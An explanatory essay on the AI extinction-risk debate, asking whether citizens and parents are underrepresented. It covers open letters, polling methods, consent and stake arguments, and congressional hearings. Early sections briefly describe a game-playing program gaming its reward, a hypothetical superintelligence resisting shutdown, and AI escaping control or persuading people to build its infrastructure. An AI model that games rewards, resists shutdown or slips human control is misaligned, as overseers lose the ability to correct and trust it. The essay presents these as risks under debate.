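# Public and parental perspectives in the AI risk debate

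## What the debate is and who has conducted it

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, how likely that is, and what companies and governments should do about it. Computer scientists, philosophers and technology executives have done most of the arguing, at first in books and on internet forums and, since 2023, in open letters and at summits. In September 2026 the subject reached a mass audience. Some people argue that the debate still involves too few people, and that ordinary citizens, especially parents, bring a view of the danger that it lacks.

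Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the ability to shape its future. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die. If machines took over every important decision and people could never regain control, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Most pollsters ask only about extinction.

### The claim that AI could end humanity

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence fell far behind. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, traces how later writers built on this idea. If developers produced a system that matched people at most intellectual work, which researchers call artificial general intelligence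 (AGI), and set it to improve itself, it would do so faster than human engineers could. The result would be superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task.

The danger of such a system comes from what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system's behavior match what people want. Developers can accidentally reward behavior they don't want. In one case, they trained a program on a computer racing game by rewarding points, and it learned to go in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The mistake was harmless in a game, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined it on a larger scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips diverts the world's resources to that end. Resisting shutdown would also serve that goal, because the system can't make paper clips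 once people switch it off. The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious, as Tom's Guide stressed for readers new to the subject in *How AI 'Could kill us all'* (2026).

The feared routes to catastrophe include people misusing AI as well as AI escaping human control. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) also lists people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. Two poll respondents who both expect AI to end humanity may therefore have quite different events in mind.

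### Why experts disagree

Many AI researchers reject the argument. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment, and argue that none of these fits AI as it stands. People supply its electricity, chips and buildings, so a system that killed them off would soon stop running. To do without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and each step in that direction would give people a chance to notice and intervene. They grant that extinction is possible but dispute that it should be a global priority, since legislators and researchers who focus on it have less time for surveillance, disinformation or the effects of AI on workers.

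These checkpoints protect people only if someone is watching and can call a halt, and competing companies may do neither. A capable system might also persuade people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues consider that objection and recommend work against present-day AI manipulation and fraud, but that is a weak reply if future systems are far more persuasive.

Participants also disagree about timing. In July 2025 Brookings argued that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, and that plenty of time remained. That judgment has held up poorly, since by September 2026 Axios was reporting large advances within a single year in autonomy, hacking ability and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

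Other critics care less about dates. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) quotes computer-security specialists, including Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits, who regards recent break-ins by AI agents as mostly security incidents. He declines to predict the future but thinks better security practice may be the more attainable place to start.

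Technical knowledge may not settle the debate. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that before asking whether AGI would help or harm humanity, one has to decide whether it will transform society at all. The answer depends on beliefs about history, in particular whether technology as a whole improves exponentially or follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. Past evidence is a poor guide to which curve applies. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent; in the United States it now stands at around 92 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed." If he is right, knowing how to build these systems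 helps less in judging the danger than one might expect.

### From forums to the general public

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published his first warning of a coming technological "singularity" in 1983. For roughly the next three decades, the discussion was mainly among futurists, philosophers and users of forums such as LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that in 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up a center for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, and that Elon Musk later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, endorsed by Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman,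 now the head of OpenAI.

The first of two open letters that made the subject news came on 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter listed several worries, with propaganda and the loss of jobs ahead of extinction. It also said that decisions about such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

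The institute counts 31,810 signatures on this letter. Anyone could sign, but the first few hundred names included experts the institute had approached personally. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of those early signatories, cautions against assuming that they agreed with every line or felt certain of the existential risk.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy or timetable, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center said that people found the most severe risks hard to raise and that it hoped a succinct text would help. The forum post announcing it, *statement on ai extinction signed by agi labs top academics*,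 expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window," the range of ideas that people treat as respectable.

The statement on AI extinction risk gained respectability from its signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

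*Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that some researchers noted that prominent signatories ran the companies whose work they called dangerous, and so could have slowed it themselves. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the May statement "openly regulatory interference." Nearly all the critics added that the two letters neglected problems AI was already causing. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against the May statement, which three laboratory heads signed, than against the March letter, whose signatories asked those laboratories to stop.

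Officials still paid attention. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and described the alarm as loudest among its developers. Fisher and Severini object that he presented one side of a divided profession as the view of experts in general. Brookings found that safety was a focus of international AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit.

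In its September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

Mass attention came a year later, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. The Tom's Guide writer's mother texted to ask why a researcher would say such a thing. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an episode of a US public radio program, addressed the same question. But the story still centered on insiders. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball complained that commentators hardly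 examined where the claims came from, assumed that the technology's makers know best, and so let the industry set the terms of the debate.

### Three ways to be underrepresented

An audience of millions can still be underrepresented, a word people use for three different complaints. The first is that few or no members of a group are among those who speak or decide. The second is that nobody who speaks or decides voices the group's opinions and interests. The third is that officials hear the group's opinions and then decide as they would have anyway.

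The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated absence from silence in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the several views of representation she distinguished. Descriptive representation concerns whether representatives look like their constituents or share their experiences. Substantive representation concerns whether they advance their constituents' preferences and interests, regardless of who the representatives are. A lack of effect is a failure of responsiveness, the degree to which decisions change with public opinion. Pitkin's scheme puts responsiveness under accountability, along with constituents' power to punish an official who ignores them.

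A group's presence in a decision-making body does not determine whether anyone there speaks for its interests. No child sits in a national legislature, so children have no descriptive representation there, but adults speak for them, sometimes to great effect, as compulsory schooling and bans on child labor show. Conversely, a committee on AI might consist entirely of parents who never raise any of the concerns that parents hold.

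Evidence for one complaint does not prove another. Lists of witnesses and signatories show who took part. Judging whether a group's opinions were represented requires knowing what the group thinks and what the speakers said. The effect of those opinions is the hardest to establish, because a law that matches majority opinion may have had other causes.

A lack of responsiveness is not always a fault. Theorists have long disagreed over whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows constituents' expressed wishes, or a trustee, who uses his or her own judgment, as Edmund Burke recommended. An official who considered a majority's fear of AI and then voted against the majority's wishes would fail as a delegate but might do well as a trustee. Pitkin suggested judging representatives by the reasons they give when they go against their constituents.

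### How to read the polls

Most of what researchers know about citizens' and parents' opinions comes from surveys, largely American ones. The best surveys use a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, for instance from a list of home addresses, and knows each person's chance of selection. Many cheaper surveys use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments.

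Even a perfect random sample can differ from the whole population by chance, and the margin of error measures how large that difference is likely to be. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95 percent level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If half of 1,000 respondents give an answer, the margin is about 3 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3 points of the true figure.

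Smaller groups have larger margins of error. If 250 of those 1,000 people are parents, the margin for parents alone is about 6 points, and the margin on the gap between parents and the other 750 adults is about 7. A five-point difference between parents and other adults in such a poll could easily be due to chance.

Pollsters also weight their results, because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. If graduates make up half of the respondents but a third of the population, the pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third. With these weights, 1,000 answers provide only as much information as about 900 unweighted ones. Weighting also corrects only for traits that the pollster measures. If people who join online panels are unusually interested in technology, weighting by age and education will not remove the difference, and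 the margin of error does not account for it. This is the main reason to treat opt-in results on AI with some care.

It does not cover the wording of questions either. A prompted question names the risk and offers a list of answers, as in "How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction?" An open-ended question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets respondents answer in their own words. The prompted version counts people who had never thought about extinction until the pollster mentioned it, while the open-ended version misses people who do worry about it but think first of their jobs. Figures from the two can differ widely without either being wrong.

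Finally, people can hold an opinion without caring much about it. Pollsters measure issue importance, which is how high people rank an issue among all those they care about, by asking them to name the country's biggest problem or to rank a list of problems. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is frightening and then vote based on the price of groceries. A politician may have more to fear from a small group that votes on a single issue than from a large majority that agrees with the group but votes on something else.

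## The argument that citizens and parents bring a missing view

John Sherman, a former television reporter, made the case for parents in a December 2023 podcast episode called "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk." According to Brockel Press' *John Sherman literally everyone on earth will die thats what he wrote* (2023), an article in *Time* magazine that March drew him to the subject. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. Sherman started a podcast about that one danger, *For Humanity*, for listeners with no technical background.

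For the seventh episode he asked mothers what they thought. In his description of it, which appears in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, he wrote that "30-something tech dudes" believe they have "our authorization to toy with killing our children," and those children's unborn children too. They do not have it, he added. The complaint is short, but it combines at least four arguments:

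1. The consent argument: nobody may impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it. Advanced AI poses a grave risk to everyone, and most people have not agreed. So developers may not go ahead.
2. The stake argument: people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Advanced AI could kill everyone, so everyone should have a say, and parents perhaps a larger one because they have more to lose.
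3. The proxy argument: AI could kill children too, but children cannot vote. Parents know their children and care about them, so parents should speak for them.
4. The knowledge argument: judging a danger takes more than estimating its probability and the number of deaths. Lay people, and parents especially, weigh things that experts leave out, so experts alone will judge badly.

Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Only the consent argument limits what developers may do. The stake and proxy arguments concern who should be heard, and the knowledge argument concerns whether hearing citizens and parents would lead to better decisions.

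### Consent and the veto problem

Sherman's word "authorization" points to an argument about consent, which doesn't depend on parenthood because people without children haven't agreed to the risk either. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research and used to work at Anthropic, made the same complaint without mentioning children in a 2026 episode of The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. According to the episode's published summary, a handful of companies are taking an enormous risk on everyone's behalf, and "almost no one signed up for it."

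Taken literally, the first premise forbids far too much. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a rule of actual consent gives everyone a veto over everyone else. Anyone could stop you from heating your house with coal, or from driving in their town, because your driving slightly raises their chance of being killed. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates," and it would rule out most technologies, including ones that save lives.

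Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can solve this problem by requiring consent only above some level of probability. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. The theory therefore has no minimum size of harm, and it has no better basis for a minimum probability. Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't help either, since reasonable people follow different rules when they don't know the odds.

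Hansson's own solution starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. He permits exposing a person to a risk only within a system of shared risks that leaves her better off and divides the gains fairly. Drivers, for example, accept the risk from one another's driving, and each comes out ahead. He requires a benefit to each person because weighing only total benefits against total risks would let a factory poison its neighbors whenever the rest of the country gained enough. The benefit can come from the system as a whole. Most drivers do nothing for the people they put at risk, so requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would stop all traffic. The gains must be divided fairly because a system that benefits everyone could still give one class most of the gains and another class the dangerous jobs.

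Under this rule, the mother in Sherman's episode loses her veto but can demand a justification. A company has to show that she and her children stand to gain a fair share of the benefits, not just that AI will benefit humanity on balance. Developers can offer benefits such as new medicines and cheaper goods, but extinction is still hard to fit into a system of exchanged risks. Such a system works because people who lose in one exchange can gain in another, and nobody survives extinction to gain anything. Hansson similarly argues that minimizing expected deaths makes sense for road accidents because there are so many that luck evens out, which it does not for a nuclear war.

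The argument also depends on the risk being grave, which experts dispute. Sherman puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 to 80 percent within two to five years, according to The AI Risk Network. If the true figure were one in a billion, building AI would be much more like driving a car. We can't determine which figure is closer to the truth through moral reasoning about consent.

A company might also reply that it already has authorization, because it operates legally under elected governments that could stop it. Citizens rarely approve a chemical plant directly, and their representatives do it for them. I think the strength of this reply depends on how carefully those representatives have considered the risk. If a legislature has never considered whether to accept a risk of extinction, its failure to intervene is poor evidence that anyone consented.

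### Who has a stake

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, say the stake argument appeals because it is simple. It holds that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them. Their introduction traces the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all.

In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) defends a very broad version. He would include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. Since almost any decision could affect almost anyone, he concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. He reasons that including people with no stake does no harm because their votes would be random and cancel out.

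Critics think that conclusion goes too far for ordinary legislation, but it suits extinction, which would affect everyone. It also shows how much Sherman's version leaves out, since a farmer in Kenya has as much to lose as a mother in Maryland but cannot vote in the United States, where the leading American laboratories operate.

Whether parents deserve a larger say is a harder question. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to a different person, who favors it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails two to one, so each person loses the vote she cares about most. All three proposals would pass if votes were weighted by stake.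 By this reasoning, if parents have more at stake in AI, their votes on it should count for more.

It isn't clear that parents have more at stake than other people. A childless woman of 20 might lose sixty years of life, and a father of 70 might lose fifteen. The father would lose his children as well, but if someone already speaks for them, adding their lives to his stake counts them twice. He is also attached to them, but people without children can be just as attached to a niece, a pupil or the future of their country. Nor could officials simply ask people how much they have at stake. Goodin warns in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that this would invite them to exaggerate. He prefers to give each person one vote on every issue, across a range of issues wide enough for differences in stakes to balance out.

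Many of the people building AI are parents too. Elon Musk has more than a dozen children, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has two sons, and Sam Altman became a father in 2025. If having a child were enough to make someone cautious, these men would already have brought that caution to their work.

Sherman's defenders can answer that a founder has a fortune and a place in history to gain, while most parents only bear the risk. Hansson would agree that this matters, because he thinks it makes a moral difference whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to get rich. Sherman's defenders can add that being a father gives a founder no authority over other people's children. Both replies support the consent argument, but they don't show that parents see something other adults miss.

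### Speaking for children

Courts appoint guardians for people who can't act for themselves, such as a child who inherits property. A good guardian must know the ward's interests and be willing to act on them. Parents usually meet both conditions, and Goodin notes that democracies already assume parents vote partly with their children in mind.

In *Pronatalist policies in low-fertility countries* (1986), the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents with custody cast votes for their children until the children come of age. He wanted to make politics "more responsive to the young generation's interests," in words quoted by the economists Bonatti and Lorenzetti. He also hoped for more generous family policies and higher birth rates. *Demeny Voting and Its Impact* describes a variant in which each parent would cast half a vote per child. It also describes a particular need for Demeny voting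 in Japan, where older voters carry so much weight.

Extra votes for parents would rarely change the outcome of a vote on AI, even with a ten-point gap in opinion between parents and other adults, and with no gap they would change nothing. Suppose a town has 100 adults, 30 of whom are parents with 40 children between them. Demeny's rule would raise the parents' share of the vote from 30 percent to 50. If 60 percent of the parents and 50 percent of the other adults wanted to slow AI down, support would rise from 53 percent of the vote to 55.

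In *Enfranchising children through proxy voting*, Rizzolli, Trombetta and colleagues find larger effects in a mathematical model, where votes for children increase both fertility and spending on the future, such as education. But parents and non-parents in the model want different things from public spending. Surveys are needed to find out whether real parents and non-parents also want different things from AI policy.

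Parents can be imperfect guardians. A father who works for a chipmaker may have trouble separating his daughter's interests from his own. Goodin suspects that grandparents would be more impartial. Older children can also speak for themselves, and may need people to listen to them more than they need someone to represent them. In April 2025, Sherman interviewed Dylan Pothier, a seventh grader worried about AI, along with his mother and teacher.

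The proxy argument weakens further when Sherman extends it to children not yet born. Goodin asks how much anyone can care about descendants 300 years away. If each person has two children, one person will have 1,024 descendants after ten generations. (Goodin gives 256, the figure for eight generations.) Nobody can feel toward all of them what a parent feels toward a child. He therefore wants laws and public institutions to protect the distant future, perhaps with a commissioner to represent it. A childless commissioner could do that job as well as a parent. If humanity goes extinct, these descendants will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who never exist.

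Finally, parents disagree with one another. Each can claim to speak for their own child, but that doesn't entitle them to speak for parents as a whole.

### What lay people weigh

The psychologist Paul Slovic provided the best evidence for the knowledge argument. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reviewed studies in which experts and several groups of lay people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each caused per year.

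The lay groups thought nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but they feared what could happen in a disastrous one. Slovic found that lay people's sense of risk rose with dread, a set of qualities that included lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. They also cared whether people took the risk voluntarily. He concluded that the public sometimes lacked information but had a richer idea of risk than experts did, and that its concerns were legitimate.

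This argument doesn't fit AI neatly. Experts have no record of annual deaths to rely on, and some of the most prominent, including Hinton and Bengio, are alarmed by the potential for catastrophe. Lay people therefore don't need to bring that concern to the debate, but they may have more to add about control, choice and fairness. For example, when Sherman explained the extinction argument to Elena Schlossberg, who has campaigned against data centers in Northern Virginia for twelve years, she doubted that AI would become self-aware but thought its mistakes could set off something irreversible. According to The AI Risk Network, much of what she said was about who pays and who profits, because residents can end up paying for power lines that serve a private company.

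Hansson gives lay people another reason not to defer entirely to experts. Experts make mistakes, and for an outsider the chance that they are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe as *p*, and an outsider thinks there is a chance *q* that their analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the probability would be *r*. The outsider's estimate should be (1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and both *q* and *r* are 5 percent, the result is about 1 in 385, or 26 times the experts' figure. But if the experts' estimate is as high as 20 percent, allowing for their mistakes may well lower it.

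The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more skeptical of lay judgment. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a possible outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18, which track the odds much better. The thought of losing a child stirs strong emotion, so a parent's fear of AI might be much the same whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

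This objection is serious, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out. Sunstein wants governments to respond to people's values but not to their factual errors, and objections to unfair or involuntary risks are largely about values. Lay people can also underestimate risks by ignoring dangers that have no familiar precedent. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein supports special precautions against some catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

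Some apparent neglect of probability may also be sensible. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would still refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger, and he sees nothing inconsistent in that, because higher stakes are a good reason to reopen a settled question. A mother who is unmoved by an engineer's "very unlikely" may be reasoning the same way.

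None of this shows that parents know more than other lay people, because Slovic's findings concern the public in general. A claim about parents needs evidence that raising children changes how people judge the danger from AI.

### A parent who wants AI sooner

In a hypothetical case, a mother has a six-year-old daughter with a fatal disease. At the current pace of research, the girl has a 5 percent chance of a cure in time. Faster AI development would raise that to 20 percent, but it would also add a 1 percent risk that everyone dies. Even with that risk, the girl's chance of survival would rise to almost 20 percent, while a healthy child's would fall by about one percentage point. The mother and the healthy child's parents would disagree about speeding up, though each would be right about what is best for their own child.

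Her case is less unusual than it looks. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If AI could end most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, while a 1 percent risk of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This comparison assumes that the technology would be extraordinarily successful and gives no weight to future generations. Still, anyone who speaks for children has to count those who might die during a delay.

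A strict consent rule fails here because it lets each side veto the other. The mother never agreed to a slowdown that might cost her daughter's life, and other parents never agreed to the extinction risk. Like the extinction risk, a law that blocks a possible cure is something people impose on the girl, even though the disease itself is not. Hansson's weaker rule does better. Under it, the mother can accept a risk for herself and perhaps for her daughter, but not for other families, who in turn owe her a justification and a fair share of the benefits. Speeding up medical AI while holding back more general systems could honor both claims, if developers can separate the two.

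The stake argument still holds, but it no longer supports caution. On Angell and Huseby's view, this mother's vote should count for more than most, and she would use it to speed up AI development.

The argument that parents can serve as proxies for children holds only for individual families. A mother who puts her own child first is doing what a guardian should. Hansson notes that people have stronger duties to their own children than to a neighbor's. Because of that loyalty, parents are good advocates for their own children but unreliable judges of what is best for children in general.

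The argument that parents have relevant knowledge still holds in a similar form. This mother knows what it is like to wait for a cure, which a panel of AI safety researchers might overlook. Other parents know different things, so there is good reason to hear from many of them, though not to expect them to agree.

### What evidence could check

No poll can show whether it is wrong to impose a risk without consent. But each argument also relies on factual claims, which lead to predictions.

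| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Most people, told about both the risks and the benefits, do not accept the risk | A majority knowingly accepts the risk in return for the benefits |
| Stake | The people who speak and decide are few and unrepresentative, and their choices differ from what the public wants | Citizens already take part widely, or decisions already follow their wishes |
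| Proxy | Parents differ from similar adults without children and give more weight to the long-term future | The gap disappears when researchers compare people of the same age, sex and education |
| Knowledge | Lay people raise concerns that experts omit, and still hold them after hearing the evidence | Their concern ignores the stated probability, or fades once they learn more |

The proxy prediction needs the most careful test. Parents of young children are mostly between their late twenties and early fifties, so comparing them with all other adults partly measures the effect of age. Following the same people before and after they have their first child would be more convincing.

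If parents thought about AI much as everyone else does, Sherman would be wrong that they bring a distinct view. This would not affect his complaint about authorization, because it doesn't depend on parents being different.

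## Who takes part: experts, lawmakers, witnesses and citizens' panels

Parents are scarce in the online community where much of the argument about AI and extinction developed, but common in the legislatures that could act on it. When parents have testified about AI as parents, they have mostly talked about chatbots and schools rather than extinction.

### Researchers and the AI safety community

No large survey of AI researchers has reported how many have children, but their sex is better documented. The Canadian company Element AI estimated in its *Global AI Talent Report 2019* that women made up 18 percent of authors at 21 leading AI conferences. That estimate is old and covers the whole field, most of which is unrelated to extinction risk.

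More is known about effective altruists and LessWrong readers, two overlapping communities that supply many of the people working on AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it has put a lot of money and effort into AI risk. Volunteers in both communities survey their own members.

The 2024 survey of effective altruists had 2,078 respondents, with a median age of 31. About 69 percent were men and 26 percent were women. The published demographic results cover race, universities, careers, politics and diet, but not parenthood.

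The 2024 LessWrong survey did ask about children, and 46 of the 273 people who answered (17 percent) had at least one. The median age was again 31, and about 81 percent of respondents were men. LessWrong's list, *Surveys*, includes a December 2025 census but not its results. All these surveys rely on volunteers, so nobody knows how well they reflect the full membership. Only 15 percent of the LessWrong respondents worked or studied in AI, so the survey describes the forum's readers better than it describes the people building or testing AI systems.

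For a rough comparison, 63 percent of respondents in YouGov's *Parents and Grandparents* had children. Much of the gap between them and the LessWrong respondents must be due to age, since many 31-year-olds will become parents later. A third of the LessWrong respondents said they planned to have children or to have more.

Age probably doesn't explain all of the difference. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 15 percent of respondents had children and 49 percent were 30 or older. Even if every parent was at least 30, only about 31 percent of that older group had children, half of YouGov's figure, which includes people in their twenties. But most of the older LessWrong readers were still in their thirties, and men and graduates tend to have children late, so the difference between these readers and similar people may be modest.

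These figures fit Sherman's remark about "30-something tech dudes" fairly well as a description of the community, but they give less support to his argument. LessWrong's readers have worried about extinction for longer than almost anyone, and few of them are parents. If people needed children of their own to take the danger seriously, one would not expect the alarm to have started among them.

### A parent inside the community

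Some parents in the community write about being parents, including Julia Wise, a longtime effective altruist, in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (Wise, 2024). She mostly imagines her children going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones." She also thinks AI might kill or incapacitate many people, bring general chaos, or make everyone rich. She compares parents today to families in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers even though factories were coming. Those families were right to do so, because factories took a long time to arrive, and she doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who leaves her children unprepared for an ordinary life.

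Her practical conclusions are mild. The children go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would be less happy at home. The family travels more, even when it means missing class, because she thinks life might be short. She keeps the children away from chatbots for now because she thinks the risk that a child will fall in love with one outweighs the benefit of early practice.

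Wise also considers whether it is fair to have children at all, which few technical papers on AI risk discuss. She thinks a reasonably happy life is worth living even if it is cut short. When she and her husband asked, their older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. One daughter, after learning about the dinosaurs, used to look out the window for asteroids. The children seem to worry more about climate change and pandas than about AI. Wise thinks this is because they hear about those subjects from more people.

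Other parents who replied to the essay disagreed with one another. One, with a three-month-old daughter, strongly wanted to give her a good world and felt an unexpected weight at being unable to ensure it. A father of four sons recalled that his own parents had let him sit at a computer in the 1980s without knowing what good would come of it, and he was inclined to trust his sons in the same way. Another commenter expected an invasion of Taiwan to set AI back by years and saw no reason to change much.

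This partly supports the knowledge argument, at least for parents. The parents in this discussion thought about schooling, honesty with children and how to live with a danger they couldn't remove, but this didn't give them a new estimate of the danger or a shared view of what governments should do about it. Wise was already an insider, so her essay can't show what a parent from outside would have said.

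### Lawmakers

According to the Pew Research Center, the median age when the current US Congress began in January 2025 was 57.5 in the House of Representatives and 64.7 in the Senate. Most Americans of that age have children, and there is no sign that politicians are an exception, though Congress keeps no official count of members who are parents.

Many people in power are parents, so Sherman could more plausibly complain that few of them are raising young children now, and that mothers of young children are especially scarce. The Vote Mama Foundation, a US non-profit that supports mothers in politics, found that mothers of children under 18 made up about 7 percent of Congress in 2022, well below their share of the adult population. A 70-year-old senator with grown children has experience as a parent, but is not currently raising a 12-year-old who has a chatbot on her phone.

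Researchers have tested whether having daughters affects how legislators vote. In *Female Socialization* (2008), the economist Ebonya Washington compared members of Congress who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Since the sex of a child is close to random, the comparison resembles an experiment. Members with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. *Family Ties?* (2019), by Costa and colleagues, found little of this effect in later Congresses. Both studies compare parents with other parents, so neither measures the effect of becoming a parent. They suggest that family life has at most a limited and unstable influence on votes, even on issues clearly connected to it.

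### Forums, summits and council hearings

Most legislators hear about AI from people they invite. In the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 guests. The first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and other technology executives, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. The eighth, in December, covered what Schumer's office called "risk, alignment, & guarding against doomsday scenarios." Its guests included Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who rejects the extinction argument, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They also included an official from the AFL-CIO, the US labor federation, and Okezue Bell, a student who ran a youth group on technology, but no one representing a parents' organization.

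A Senate hearing that July had an even narrower witness list. A Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two professors, Bengio and Stuart Russell, about the dangers of advanced AI, including biological weapons and loss of control. Experts are a natural choice for a technical question, and they can also be parents. Bengio has said that thinking about his children and grandson moved him to speak out.

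International summits followed the same pattern at first. The British government invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the summit's declaration warned that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. More than 100 unions, charities and other groups had protested in an open letter that the summit shut out the people and workers whom AI would affect most. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave the public more of a say, with an online consultation beforehand that drew more than 10,000 people. But by then, as Brookings observed, policymakers had turned away from existential risk, and less of the summit's agenda concerned extinction.

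The newest case is the New York City Council's hearing on AI safety on October 5, 2026. According to KSAT, the witnesses included people from the AI companies and employees who had recently left them. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group outside City Hall with signs calling for restrictions on AI. Any New Yorker can ask to testify before a council committee, so the hearing was more open than Schumer's meetings, but the news coverage still focused on the insiders.

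A committee chair can change the mix of witnesses. Kristen Gonzalez, chair of the New York State Senate's technology committee, put labor representatives on the first panel of a January 2026 hearing on AI in what the committee called high-risk settings. She did so because the committee regards workers as essential partners in deciding how AI develops (New York State Senate, 2026). Gonzalez opened the hearing with harms that had already occurred, such as alleged discrimination by résumé-screening software and chatbots that had driven vulnerable users toward self-harm.

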